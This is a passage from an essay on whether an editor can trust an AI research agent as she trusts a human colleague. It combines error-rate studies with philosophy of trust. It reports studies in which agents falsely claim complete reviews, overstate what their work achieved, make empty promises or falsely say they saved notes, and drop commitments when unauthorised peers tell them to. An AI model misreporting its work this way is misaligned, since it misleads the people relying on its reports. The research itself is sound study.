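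More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were relevant. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. If they are right, a long, heavily cited memo deserves more suspicion than a short one.

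AI systems sometimes cite web pages that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten AI systems had given as sources. Between 3 and 13 per cent were dead and had left no trace in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have been real. The rate was 10.7 per cent for the two systems built for long research reports and 4.8 per cent for the eight that ran a simple search. The models tested dated from 2025 or earlier. In a further test, three models, two of them slightly newer, left fewer than 1 per cent of their links broken once they had a tool for testing them. Such a tool does not check whether a live page supports the claim.

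A citation that passes both tests may still point to an unreliable page. Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that checks the whole chain, from the claim to the citation to the passage to the reliability of the source, so nobody knows what share of an agent's cited claims would pass all four steps.

Papers published under human names also contain invented references. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes an examination of 2.5 million papers that found nearly 3,000 biomedical papers citing works that don't exist. The rate in 2025 was more than 12 times the rate in 2023, and one of the researchers, Maxim Topaz, considers the count an underestimate. The count amounts to about one paper in 900. At the rate that Baethge and Jergas found, a medical article with 30 citations would contain about five that misrepresent their source.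 Journal readers will therefore encounter misrepresented sources far more often than invented references, which get more attention partly because they are so easy to prove.

In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned a lawyer whose brief in *Mata v. Avianca* cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Lists of such incidents can show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because nobody has checked the citations in all the filings that went unchallenged.

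### Errors in the news

Researchers usually measure newspaper errors by sending articles to the people who appear in them and asking what was wrong. Scott Maier did this in 2005 with 14 American newspapers and about 4,800 people, who found at least one error in 61 per cent of the stories. They counted misquotations and misleading emphasis as well as wrong names and dates, so a reporter would dispute some of these errors.

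The largest test of AI systems on the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each assistant to use the broadcaster's own articles where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant issue in 45 per cent.

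That figure covers more than false statements. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 per cent of answers, such as a missing source or one that did not support the claim. Only 20 per cent had significant issues with accuracy. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12 per cent badly altered the quotation, made it up or attributed it to the wrong speaker. Gemini raised the total considerably, with significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, against 30 to 37 per cent for the other three assistants.

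The figures of 61 and 45 per cent do not show that newspapers were less accurate than chatbots, because the studies counted different things. Maier counted any error that a person in the story noticed, while the broadcasters counted only significant issues and included missing context. An article also contains many more facts than a short answer. The broadcasters did not test journalists on the same 30 questions for comparison. They also compete with the assistants for readers, which may have made them strict.

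Among the BBC's own answers, the share with significant issues fell from 51 per cent in December 2024 to 37 per cent in the middle of 2025. The comparison is rough because the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free ones in the second. Sylwia Markowska of the Polish readership body PBC wrote in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (2026) that a Polish repeat of the study, presented in January 2026, gave similar results. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, the models behind the tested assistants, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were well out of date.

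Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes a smaller, harder test by Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal. Every day for a month, Roy asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Quebec, with a link to an article for each. Of the 839 links they gave, 311 led to an actual article, and only 142 of those articles fully matched the chatbot's summary. Finding today's news is difficult for a system that gets most of its information from training done months earlier, so these rates probably don't apply to questions about settled facts.

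### Work that nobody did

A false statement about the work, such as "I checked this date against the court's website," does a different kind of damage than a wrong date in a memo, because the editor uses statements about the work to decide what needs checking.

People make such false statements too, as when a scientist fabricates data and reports measurements that never took place. In Daniele Fanelli's 2009 meta-analysis of surveys, about 2 per cent of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. In 2022, Gopalakrishna and colleagues surveyed Dutch researchers with a method that hides each person's answer, and found higher rates of 4.3 per cent for fabrication and 4.2 per cent for falsification in the previous three years. Milder forms of misreporting are probably much more common. Simkin and Roychowdhury noticed in 2003 that scientists often copy misprinted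 citations from one another's reference lists, and estimated that only about a fifth of those who cite a paper have read it. Their estimate assumes that anyone who copies a misprint has not read the original, which won't always be true.

There are now direct measurements for AI agents, because software can record everything an agent does. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models folders of files to review, including a set of mathematical proofs and the code of a billing service. Every folder was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers asked each model for a review and an account of what it had covered, and put no pressure on it to hide anything. They counted a file as touched if the model had seen even one line unique to that file.

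In 774 of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. It admitted this in 152 runs, didn't mention it in 213 and claimed a complete review in 409. Even if it also claimed a complete review in all 366 runs where it did touch every file, more of these claims were false than true. More capable models from the same company were no better at disclosing that they had skipped files. When the researchers required agents to share the work with helper agents, more runs touched every file, but the agent still didn't disclose the skipped files in 83 to 100 per cent of the incomplete runs, depending on the model.

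Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of them, while agents that had touched every file missed 32 per cent. These rates are weak evidence about everyday work, because the researchers tested only five scenarios and designed the folders to make thorough review difficult, since simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

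In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for real software developers and compared each with the log of what the agent had done. In 37 per cent of the reports, they found at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support. The accuracy figures for their detection software imply that about one in five of the individual claims was of this kind.

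Agents seem to exaggerate real work more often than they invent it. Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 false or unsupported claims that agents had admitted to after a user objected. Of these, 69 per cent exaggerated what real work had achieved, and only 4 per cent misstated what the agent had done or when. In one case, an agent successfully tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and told the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung at once. In another, an agent reported that a fix was running and healthy when the healthy system was still the old version. The sample leans towards claims that fail in front of the user, because a developer notices when a plugin hangs but may never find out that an agent skipped a file. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an equally easy failure to miss, in which a chatbot says it has set a reminder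 but no reminder exists.

It is not clear why agents do this. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards reports that look complete, because graders can't easily tell a finished job from a convincing summary, but they did not test this.

Suppose the editor asks her agent to compare each claim with its source and log the result, and the first 300 entries show no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate should be below about 1 per cent. If the agent opened the source only half the time, she has 150 checks and a bound of 2 per cent. If it skipped the long court judgments but logged them as checked, she has no evidence about claims that rely on them, and she can't see this from the log. Collecting more entries in the same way won't fix the problem.

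### Wrong one time in ten

Suppose the editor has a good estimate of how often her colleague and her AI agent are wrong, and it is one claim in ten for each. She should still treat them differently if they make different kinds of errors.

Some errors are much easier to find than others. Anyone who reads the number will notice a fall of six million per cent a year, and a dead link takes a second to discover. It takes far more effort to find an unsuitable way of fitting a trend, or a working link to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. As before, a check costs 20, a printed error 1,000 and a repair 100. Suppose two sources are wrong equally often, so that an unchecked claim from either has an expected cost of 100. If a check catches 90 per cent of the first source's errors, checking lowers the expected cost to 39. If it catches only 20 per cent of the second's, checking raises the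 expected cost to 102, so she would do better not to check and to accept the expected loss of 100, which is more than twice what the first source costs her.

Errors also cluster, so a checker who knows where they tend to occur is more likely to find them. In the broadcasters' study, 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 48 per cent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. If four of the forty claims in the editor's memo are wrong and she checks five at random, she has a 43 per cent chance of checking at least one of the four. If she knows that all four are among the ten quotations and checks five of those, the chance is 98 per cent. Clustering works against her if she asks the same agent for a second opinion, because it will probably make the same choices again, as the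 #fincap runs did.

The last difference is whether the source flags its uncertainty. A colleague who writes "couldn't confirm this one" beside claim seventeen shows the editor where to use one of her five checks. The news assistants seldom flagged uncertainty in 2025. They declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, and the journalists who rated them complained that they sounded confident even when the facts were in doubt. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, the agents whose reports disclosed skipped files missed 77 per cent of the planted defects, more than any other group, but anyone who read those reports would have known that the review was unfinished.

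## Commitment as a ground for trust

Suppose the editor's colleague has checked the quotations in each of his last twenty memos, although nobody asked him to. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that he has checked them in tonight's memo is 21/22, or about 95 per cent. If he didn't check them, the editor has no grounds for complaint, because he was never obliged to. But if he had agreed to verify every quotation, she could blame him for not doing so and ask him why.

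His agreement would also affect what she can expect, because it gives him a reason to do the checks even when he is tired and to warn her if he can't. It also covers cases that his record doesn't. If all twenty memos quoted printed reports and tonight's quotes a recorded interview, his record is a poor guide, but an agreement to verify every quotation includes the recording. To rely on the agreement, she needs evidence that he keeps his word. She may know much more about that than about how he checks quotations, since she has seen him keep or break promises about deadlines, phone calls and days off.

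### The missing reminder

The philosopher Katherine Hawley based her 2014 account of trust on this difference. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (Tallant, 2017) sets out her definitions. In her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not to rely on them to meet it. If they have no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate.

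In *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, Hawley imagines trusting a colleague to remind her of a meeting and feeling cross when no reminder comes. Hawley is at fault, because the colleague had no obligation to remind her. A reminder would have been kind, but neither giving one nor failing to would show whether the colleague was trustworthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of her examples, in which someone reliably brings too much lunch to work. Other people may come to depend on the leftovers, but nobody has promised them any.

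The same reasoning applies when lives are at stake. Two armed strangers meet in the Wild West, and neither has committed to sparing the other. One may be quite sure that the other won't shoot, but on Hawley's account it would be a mistake either to trust or to distrust him to hold his fire. If he shoots, he shows many vices but not untrustworthiness.

Hawley counts almost any undertaking as a commitment, whether explicit or implicit, weighty or trivial. A role can confer a commitment that its holder never stated. The commitment does not have to be made to the person who trusts. If a parent drinks several glasses of wine because a friend has promised their daughter a lift home from a party, the parent trusts the friend to keep that promise. Similarly, the editor can trust her colleague to keep a promise he made to the newspaper's lawyer.

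Because many commitments are implicit, people can easily disagree about which ones exist, and Hawley thinks these mismatched expectations can lead to distrust. The editor might assume that anyone who writes a research memo has checked its quotations against the originals, while her colleague assumes that copying them from a news agency is enough. Unless they talk briefly about this beforehand, she will end up thinking him careless and he will think her unfair.

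Motives play no part in Hawley's definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who meets a commitment is trustworthy in that respect whatever her motive, and one can trust her without believing that she will act because of the commitment. The account therefore covers many cases, but it leaves open whether making a commitment makes someone more likely to meet it. *Demoralising Trust* defends a rival version, in which trusting someone involves expecting the commitment itself to motivate them. The rival fits the editor's reasoning better, because her colleague's promise makes her more confident that he will do the checks mainly by motivating him. It may also be a sign that he meant to do them anyway. If promises don't motivate him, she learns little from this one about whether he will do the checks, even though he now owes them to her.

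### Promising too much, or nothing

An honest and kind person can still be untrustworthy. Hawley describes someone who can't say no, takes on too much, and then misses deadlines or stays up late and does a slapdash job. She also describes someone who overestimates his skills. Neither means to deceive anyone, and Hawley thinks many people are untrustworthy in these ways much more often than through dishonesty.

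Suppose the memo contains ten quotations, each takes fifteen minutes to verify, and the colleague has two hours, which is enough time for eight. If he promises to verify all ten, he will either break the promise or rush, and in both cases the editor won't know which quotations to worry about. He would do better to promise eight and tell the editor which two he is leaving out. If one of the ten is in Portuguese, which he reads badly, he shouldn't promise to verify that one however much time he has. On Hawley's account, competence is part of trustworthiness because a trustworthy person doesn't commit to more than she can do. She must also know what she can do, as Hardwig required of scientists.

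Hawley thinks that it is also a vice to avoid breaking commitments by making hardly any. Her examples are people who only ever offer to try to meet a deadline, never take on extra responsibilities, or never volunteer information in case it is wrong. A colleague who writes "unconfirmed" beside all forty claims breaks no promise but leaves the editor with nearly all the work.

### The retailer's promise

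Tallant accepts much of this but thinks Hawley's definitions are wrong as they stand. In his main example, Hillary is thinking of buying a Christmas present from an online retailer that promises to deliver in time for Christmas. She has used the company before and knows its staff intend to keep the promise. Then she remembers that a local shop sells the same thing for less, and she buys it there because she likes to support local businesses. She believes the retailer has a commitment to deliver on time, but she doesn't rely on it to do so. By Hawley's definition she distrusts the retailer, which seems plainly false. Tallant thinks she trusts it. If so, the definition of trust fails as well, because it requires reliance.

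A defender of Hawley could reply that the retailer made its promise to its customers, and Hillary never became one. It has no commitment to deliver her present, so she neither trusts nor distrusts it to do that. This deals with her own parcel, but the retailer is still committed to delivering to everyone who did order, and Hillary isn't relying on it to do that either. Under Hawley's definition, she would therefore distrust the company to deliver other people's parcels, as would every other shopper who knows about the promise and goes elsewhere.

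Tallant repairs both definitions. In his version, to distrust someone is to decline to rely on them because of doubts about whether they will do what is expected. To trust someone is either to rely on them or to believe that one could if the need arose. Kelsall, another philosopher, removes reliance from the definition, so that to trust someone is to believe that they would keep a commitment if one relied on them to keep it. In one of Kelsall's examples, a regulator must treat three organisations alike. Because one of them is untrustworthy, it imposes strict rules on all three. It can still trust the other two, just as the editor can trust a colleague whose memos get routine spot checks.

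Tallant's example requires changes to Hawley's definitions but not to her main idea, since both repairs keep the commitment and change only the part about reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two harder cases. Jason D'Cruz describes a financier who buys insurance that pays out if certain borrowers default. He believes they have a commitment to repay and doesn't rely on them to do it, but he doesn't seem to distrust them. Tallant's repair helps here only if the financier has no doubts about the borrowers, and he presumably has some.

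The other case, from Andrew Kirton, involves a sailor whose ship had sunk. He trusted his rescuers to ignore their commitment to save the officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while he was struggling in the water. The rescuers saved the officers first anyway, and he felt betrayed. If he did trust them, people can trust others to break a commitment. Defenders of the account could answer that the rescuers had a further commitment to help whoever was in most danger. But if they can always find another commitment to fit the case, the account no longer explains very much.

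### Goodwill, assurances and ropes

Baier holds that trusting someone involves relying on their goodwill, which helps explain why motives often seem to matter. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) repeats Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff properly only because he fears legal sanctions. He keeps his commitments to them, but they would hardly call him trustworthy. But people also trust strangers without assuming they feel any goodwill, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Hawley adds that one can distrust somebody for being careless, even if he wishes everyone well. The editor would do better to choose a conscientious rival than a careless friend to verify quotations.

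In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman thinks trust is clearest when someone accepts an invitation to trust. When the colleague says he will check the quotations, he gives the editor a reason to plan on it and takes on an obligation to be worth relying on. If she trusts him, she accepts that reason without first collecting evidence that he is reliable. But she stays alert to evidence that he isn't, and would stop relying on him if she found any.

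Hinchman also separates keeping a promise from carrying it out to the letter. Suppose the colleague compares every quotation with its source, notices that one of the sources is a satirical website, and says nothing because he promised only to compare the words. He has betrayed the editor's trust even though he did what he said he would do. Suppose instead that he learns the article no longer uses any quotations, can't reach the editor, and spends the two hours checking its figures. He has kept the promise, though not to the letter. A colleague who knows what a check is for can adapt it to the circumstances, so his promise may be worth more than its wording suggests.

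Other philosophers think that people can trust things that aren't people. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes trusting a climbing rope by putting doubts about it out of mind, and trusting an online calendar by going to whatever events it lists. According to Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, this attitude consists of dispositions to accept at once that the thing will work and to turn aside questions about accepting it. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, also thinks that people can trust objects, and describes trust as a basic stance that people need before they can form any justified beliefs.

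Nguyen's description fits how a busy editor may come to treat an agent whose last fifty claims were right. But the attitude Nguyen describes isn't itself a reason to rely on anything, since a climber can have it towards a frayed rope. The climber's attitude is sensible if someone has inspected the rope and will inspect it again.

### The program that misses tumours

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". One of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) report this remark in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* before trying to defend the idea. Nguyen's account would easily allow people to trust an AI tool, but on the other accounts, whether they can depends on whether a program can have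 goodwill, give an assurance or have a commitment.

Ryan argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. If trust required only confidence in a system, belief in its competence and vulnerability to its mistakes, people could trust AI, but Ryan considers this mere reliance because it leaves no room for betrayal. If trust requires goodwill, the system has to care that someone is counting on it, and Ryan holds that AI systems cannot care because they have no feelings. If trust requires an obligation, the system has to be something that people can properly blame, and Ryan thinks that only moral agents qualify. This is no reason to distrust AI, since Ryan sees a middle ground between trust and distrust. For example, eBay buyers rely on its website and algorithms, but they trust the company and its staff.

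Ryan wrote in 2020 about systems that perform narrow tasks, and assumed that they feel nothing. Someone who doubts this about current language models would have to reconsider whether such models can have goodwill. The answer would make no difference on Hawley's account, which leaves out motives. The difficulty in applying her account is whether a program can have a commitment at all.

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that designers' intentions could take the place of commitments. On that view, a cancer-diagnosis program whose design left it unable to recognise the simplest tumours would be no less trustworthy than one that finds them, because it would do everything its design requires. They also object to Hawley's view that one can be trustworthy by avoiding commitments. A self-driving car that won't accept any destination breaks no commitments,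 but it isn't trustworthy.

They propose that an AI system's obligations come from its function, and that functions can come from history as well as design. The heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts benefited animals by pumping it, which helps explain why hearts still exist. Similarly, a knife's function is to cut, both because its maker intends it to and because knives still exist as a result of earlier ones cutting well. On this view, diagnostic programs exist partly because programs of that kind recognise tumours, so one that can't is malfunctioning, whatever its design. If design and history conflict, history takes priority. An AI system is trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to meet the obligations its function gives it.

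This gives the editor a standard to apply. If research agents exist because people benefit from accurate claims with real sources, an agent that invents a court case has malfunctioned, even if the company's terms of use warn her about mistakes. The standard is less clear for a general-purpose language model, which may also write poems and keep people company. Simion and Kelp let obligations vary with the type of system and the context, but people could still disagree about why a particular model has stayed in use. If users keep using it partly because its answers please them, pleasing them may be part of its function too.

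A function also doesn't give the editor anyone to blame. Philip Nickel, whose view Viehoff describes, accepts this for medical AI. He thinks people can trust the system, in the sense of expecting it to serve its purpose, and blame its designer if it fails. This describes the editor's position quite well. Ryan would object to calling this trust, but he also holds that responsibility stays with the people who build and use the system.

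### Holding the ladder

Zanotti and colleagues think that trust in people and trust in AI are two separate concepts with a common core. In both cases someone is at risk, needs the other party to be reliable, and wants more than reliability. If Jessie holds a rickety ladder, the person climbing it can count on both Jessie's strength and Jessie's moral obligation not to let go on purpose. An AI system has no such obligation, but people can ask for fairness, transparency and respect for their autonomy instead.

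One of their examples is software for detecting skin cancer, which has matched or beaten doctors in tests but in some cases performs significantly worse on dark skin. This is a serious failing, but it isn't clear that describing it requires a concept of trust, since the software's track record, broken down by skin tone, would show that it is less reliable for some patients. Transparency supports their case better, since someone may reasonably want to know how a program reached a decision about them even if its decisions are usually right.

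The two-concept proposal hasn't settled the debate. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) calls it "somewhat disheartening" that the debate continues and sees no end to it. Experiments on trust in AI haven't helped much, because researchers measure trust in many different ways. Ferrario also describes a "contractual" approach derived from Hawley, in which an AI system deserves trust if and only if it works as it is supposed to in the setting where people use it. Since the designers decide which capabilities the system must maintain, the approach seems open to Simion and Kelp's objection about bad design.

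Ferrario starts with reliance, which everyone agrees people can place in machines, and treats trust as a measurable property of it. Other things being equal, people trust a system more when they monitor it less and expect to gain more from relying on it. Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to read X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all accept the system's correct readings and overrule its wrong ones. But Bob also keeps going back to its documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His decisions are as good as his colleagues', but he spends far more effort on them because he trusts the system less.

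On this account, the editor's trust is largely a matter of how much she leaves unchecked, so she still has to decide when a check is worth the effort. She can apply the account to both her colleague and her agent because it doesn't mention betrayal or blame. For the same reason, it can't explain what her colleague did wrong if he broke his promise. Ferrario doesn't expect everyone to accept it, and thinks trust may turn out to matter less than reliance in people's dealings with AI.

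### Testimony or a thermometer

The editor has to decide what kind of evidence the agent's output gives her, whatever she calls her attitude to the agent. If her colleague tells her that a court ruled on 3 May, she has testimony, whereas a thermometer showing 19 degrees gives her a reading. Hinchman draws a similar contrast, following the philosopher Paul Grice. People treat clouds as evidence of rain because the two go together. A speaker can instead give a hearer a reason to believe something by inviting the hearer to take their word and accepting responsibility for it.

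It is hard to find anyone who has vouched for an agent's sentence about the court, though the sentence looks like testimony. The company that built the agent never considered the date, and if Ryan is right, the agent can't take responsibility for it. Simion and Kelp hold that telling people things has the function of producing knowledge in hearers, so a speaker who doesn't know what she is talking about does it badly. One could apply the same norm to an agent, but there would still be nobody who had vouched for the date.

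If the output is testimony, the evidence the editor needs depends on which side is right in the older dispute about newcomers, but both positions are harder to apply to an AI agent. Anti-reductionists let a hearer believe a speaker unless she notices signs of trouble, such as hesitation or vagueness, but these may mean something different in a language model's prose, or nothing. Measured error rates for AI agents also give the editor a reason to doubt the memo before she reads it. On the reductionist side, Fricker's assumption that speakers are sincere may not apply to an agent, because it is based on what people are usually like.

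If the agent's output is an instrument reading, the editor is not entitled to believe it by default. People believe a thermometer because someone has compared it with known temperatures over a certain range and they have no reason to think it has changed since. To believe the agent on the same basis, the editor would need a measured error rate for its current version on claims like those in the memo.

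The difference matters most when the agent describes its own work. If "verified" is testimony, it gives her a reason to move on to the next claim, but if it is a reading, she first has to find out whether marked claims are more likely to be correct. Suppose the agent marks thirty of its forty claims as verified, and four of the forty are wrong. If three of the wrong claims are marked, the error rate is one in ten for marked and unmarked claims alike, so the mark doesn't help her find the errors. If only one wrong claim is marked, the error rate is one in thirty for marked claims and three in ten for the others. Checking five unmarked claims would then find 1.5 errors on average, compared with 0.5 for five claims chosen at random, assuming the checks are perfect. She can use past memos to find out which case is closer to the truth, without deciding whether an agent can give testimony.

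Many of the agent's claims are better described as testimony from others. If it quotes a sentence from a judgment and links to the document, it is only passing on the judge's words. The editor needs evidence that the court is a good source, which she already has, and that the agent copied the words correctly, which she can get by opening the link. If a claim has no source, she can find one herself or use the agent's measured error rate for claims of that kind.

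### What the editor would do differently

The outcome of several of these disputes wouldn't change what the editor does tonight. Even if everyone agreed with Ryan that "trust" is the wrong word for software, the editor would still need to know how often the agent is wrong. Viehoff suggests that it doesn't matter whether people's concept of trust covers machines, as long as they share the concept and know what they are doing.

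Word choice can matter when people don't share a concept. Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy takes responsibility away from the people who make and use it. Viehoff points to a risk in reserving the word "trust" for agents. If people can trust only agents, they can distrust only agents, which makes it harder to express distrust of a bad tool. "Unreliable" would do in most cases, though it doesn't imply that the tool ought to have done better. Which risk is greater depends on how people respond to the words, which philosophers can't discover by argument alone.

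An anti-reductionist view of testimony might let her accept the agent's claims by default. It is safer to treat them as instrument readings, at least until she has a record of the agent's accuracy. This may lead to some unnecessary checks, but if she wrongly accepts the claims by default, she may print false ones because they were fluent and came with an assurance.

It also matters whether an agent's commitment is useful in the way a colleague's is. The colleague's promise was useful for an unfamiliar kind of quotation because he had kept his word about many other things. If an agent that writes "I will verify every quotation" nearly always does so, even on unfamiliar tasks, the sentence is useful to the editor whether or not it counts as a promise. She learns nothing from the sentence if it makes no difference to what the agent does next, even if the agent has obligations of the kind that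 Simion and Kelp describe. She could test whether it makes a difference by giving the agent similar memos to write, asking for the commitment in only half of them, and comparing the logs of what it did.

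## Who remains to keep a promise and answer for errors

On Monday the editor's colleague agrees to check ten quotations against a court transcript that will come out on Thursday. His agreement is useful to her only if three conditions are met. He has to remember it on Thursday. He has to be much the same sort of worker as before, because all her evidence about him comes from earlier weeks. And if a quotation turns out to be wrong a month later, he has to be around to explain the mistake, help correct it and take the blame.

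A person usually has all three kinds of continuity, while an AI agent routinely has some without the others. People can also lose one and keep the rest. Someone with a concussion may forget a promise but remain just as conscientious, and a freelancer who leaves the trade may remember everything but stop answering emails.

| | Memory of the undertaking | Stable dispositions | Answering questions later |
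|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Usually | Mostly, with slow change | Yes, while he stays in touch |
| Agent without stored memory | Only within one conversation | Yes, while the model stays the same | Without access to what it did |
| Agent with stored memory | If it saved a note and reads it | Yes, while the model stays the same | From its notes and logs |
| Same agent after the provider replaces the model | If the notes survive | Unknown until someone tests it | A different model answers from the old notes |

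Without stored memory, an agent that promised on Monday to check the quotations starts Thursday's conversation with no record of that promise. If the editor asks it a month later why claim seventeen was wrong, it will answer, but it can base its answer only on the memo, as any other reader would. Stored memory, often a file of notes that the software adds to each new conversation, solves part of this problem. If the provider then replaces the model, the new model can read about Monday's promise, but the editor's evidence about how the agent behaves came from the old model.

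A fixed model version can be more consistent than a person on some tasks because it doesn't get tired or bored during a long task. In #fincap, for instance, methods varied far less across AI runs than across human teams. This consistency is useful if the method is right, and it keeps a measured error rate valid for longer. But it lasts only while the agent's instructions and tools also stay the same, and an operator can change those without changing the model.

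### Reminders that nobody will send

A colleague can forget a promise, but an agent can also make one it has no means of keeping. Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if the agent promises to do something after its current turn that neither its tools nor the way it runs makes possible. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back to the user. A chatbot that runs only when somebody writes to it can't send a reminder at nine tomorrow, so "I'll remind you at nine" is an empty promise. Anyone who knows how the chatbot runs can spot this when the promise is made, whereas the editor has to wait until Thursday to learn whether her colleague kept his word.

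Tang and colleagues put together 293 requests that invite such promises, like reminding someone to pay the rent or remembering a shellfish allergy for next time. They tested the requests in five setups. The first had no tools, and the second had tools that do nothing after the turn ends, such as a calculator. The other three each added one ability to the second: scheduling tasks, saving notes between conversations, or passing work to human staff. A response failed if it contained an empty promise or falsely reported that the agent had already done the job. It also failed if the agent made a promise it could have kept but didn't use the tool needed to keep it.

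Four small models whose weights anyone can download failed in 45.9 per cent of responses when they had no tools and no information about how they ran. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4 per cent, mainly because it usually told users that it couldn't do what they wanted. The comparison is uneven because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the responses, including its own. It was stricter than the human annotators, but even if every failure they would have disputed counts as a success, the small models' rate is still 31.5 per cent.

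Giving the small models memory lowered their failure rate only to 28.8 per cent. In about a tenth of the responses in that setup, the model claimed to have saved something without using the memory tool. An editor who buys an agent with stored memory may therefore find on Thursday that a note the agent claimed to save on Monday doesn't exist.

Tang and colleagues tested three remedies. The simplest was to tell the model a few facts, for instance that it runs only when the user sends a message. The second added instructions to use the right tool or admit that the job was impossible. The third ran an automatic check on each finished reply and had the model rewrite the ones that failed. The table shows the percentage-point changes in the small models' failure rates, which started at 45.9 per cent without tools and 14.8 per cent with a scheduler.

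| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The facts helped only where the models could do nothing anyway. The instructions prevented more failures but led the models to turn down reminders they could have set. Rewriting worked best, though it also raised refusals by 5 points in the setup with memory. It can't set a reminder that the first draft failed to set, but it replaces a false promise with an honest admission, so the user at least knows to make other arrangements.

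These rates come from requests that all ask for something to be done later. In a sample of about 49,000 replies from 2023 and 2024, by assistants without tools, Tang and colleagues estimate about 0.4 empty promises per 1,000 replies. The rate was low because few users made such requests. People who delegate long tasks to agents make them much more often.

### "Don't bother with the quotations"

Suppose the agent can keep its promise, but on Wednesday another reporter tells it not to bother. A human colleague would probably check with the editor first, because he made the promise to her and only she can let him off. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents follow this rule. It used 1,440 workplace chats, written for the study, in which someone asks an assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room once the agenda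 is final. The assistant makes the same promise every time. In most of the chats, someone then tries to cancel the promise. That may be the person who asked, a deputy they have named, a peer or their manager, and sometimes the message comes from a bot.

When the chats included no rule about who could cancel, small and large models tended to make opposite mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, carried out the promise in 69 per cent of runs after the person who had asked for it called it off directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then went ahead a few messages later. Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model from the same family, never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs after a peer told it to. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83 per cent. Obedience explains only part of this, since the two models also failed to act in 31 and 17 per cent of runs, respectively, when nobody had cancelled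 anything. When the person who had asked cancelled and a peer then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models wrongly followed the peer in at least two-thirds of runs.

A paragraph stating who may cancel a promise raised the share of fully correct runs from 50 to 81 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 35 to 63 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B. It didn't stop small models from carrying out cancelled promises, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the models losing track of what had happened. Merely reminding the models whom they had promised made this error more common in three of the four cases compared. Gemma, another small model, carried out 74 per cent of cancelled promises with the reminder, up from 53 per cent, because the reminder still listed the promise as open.

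Wei and colleagues then let five of the models keep their own ledger of promises and later changes. With the ledger, Qwen3.5-9B carried out 6 per cent of cancelled promises, down from 67 per cent. But without a rule about who may cancel, all five models often recorded cancellations from people who had no right to make them. GPT-6 Luna got 83 per cent of runs fully right with both the ledger and the rule, against 49 per cent with the rule alone. If the editor shares an agent with the rest of the newsroom, she should tell it who can change her requests and have it keep a ledger she can read.

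### Why the next memo matters

To keep a promise, a colleague needs a reason as well as a memory of it. Russell Hardin's account of trust, which he called encapsulated interest, offers one. On this account, people trust someone when they expect that person to look after their interests because doing so also serves that person's own. The main reason it does, in Hardin's words, is that "you value the continuation of our relationship". The quotation comes from a passage in his 2002 book quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. The editor's colleague wants her to keep giving him work, so he comes to share some of her interest in accurate quotations.

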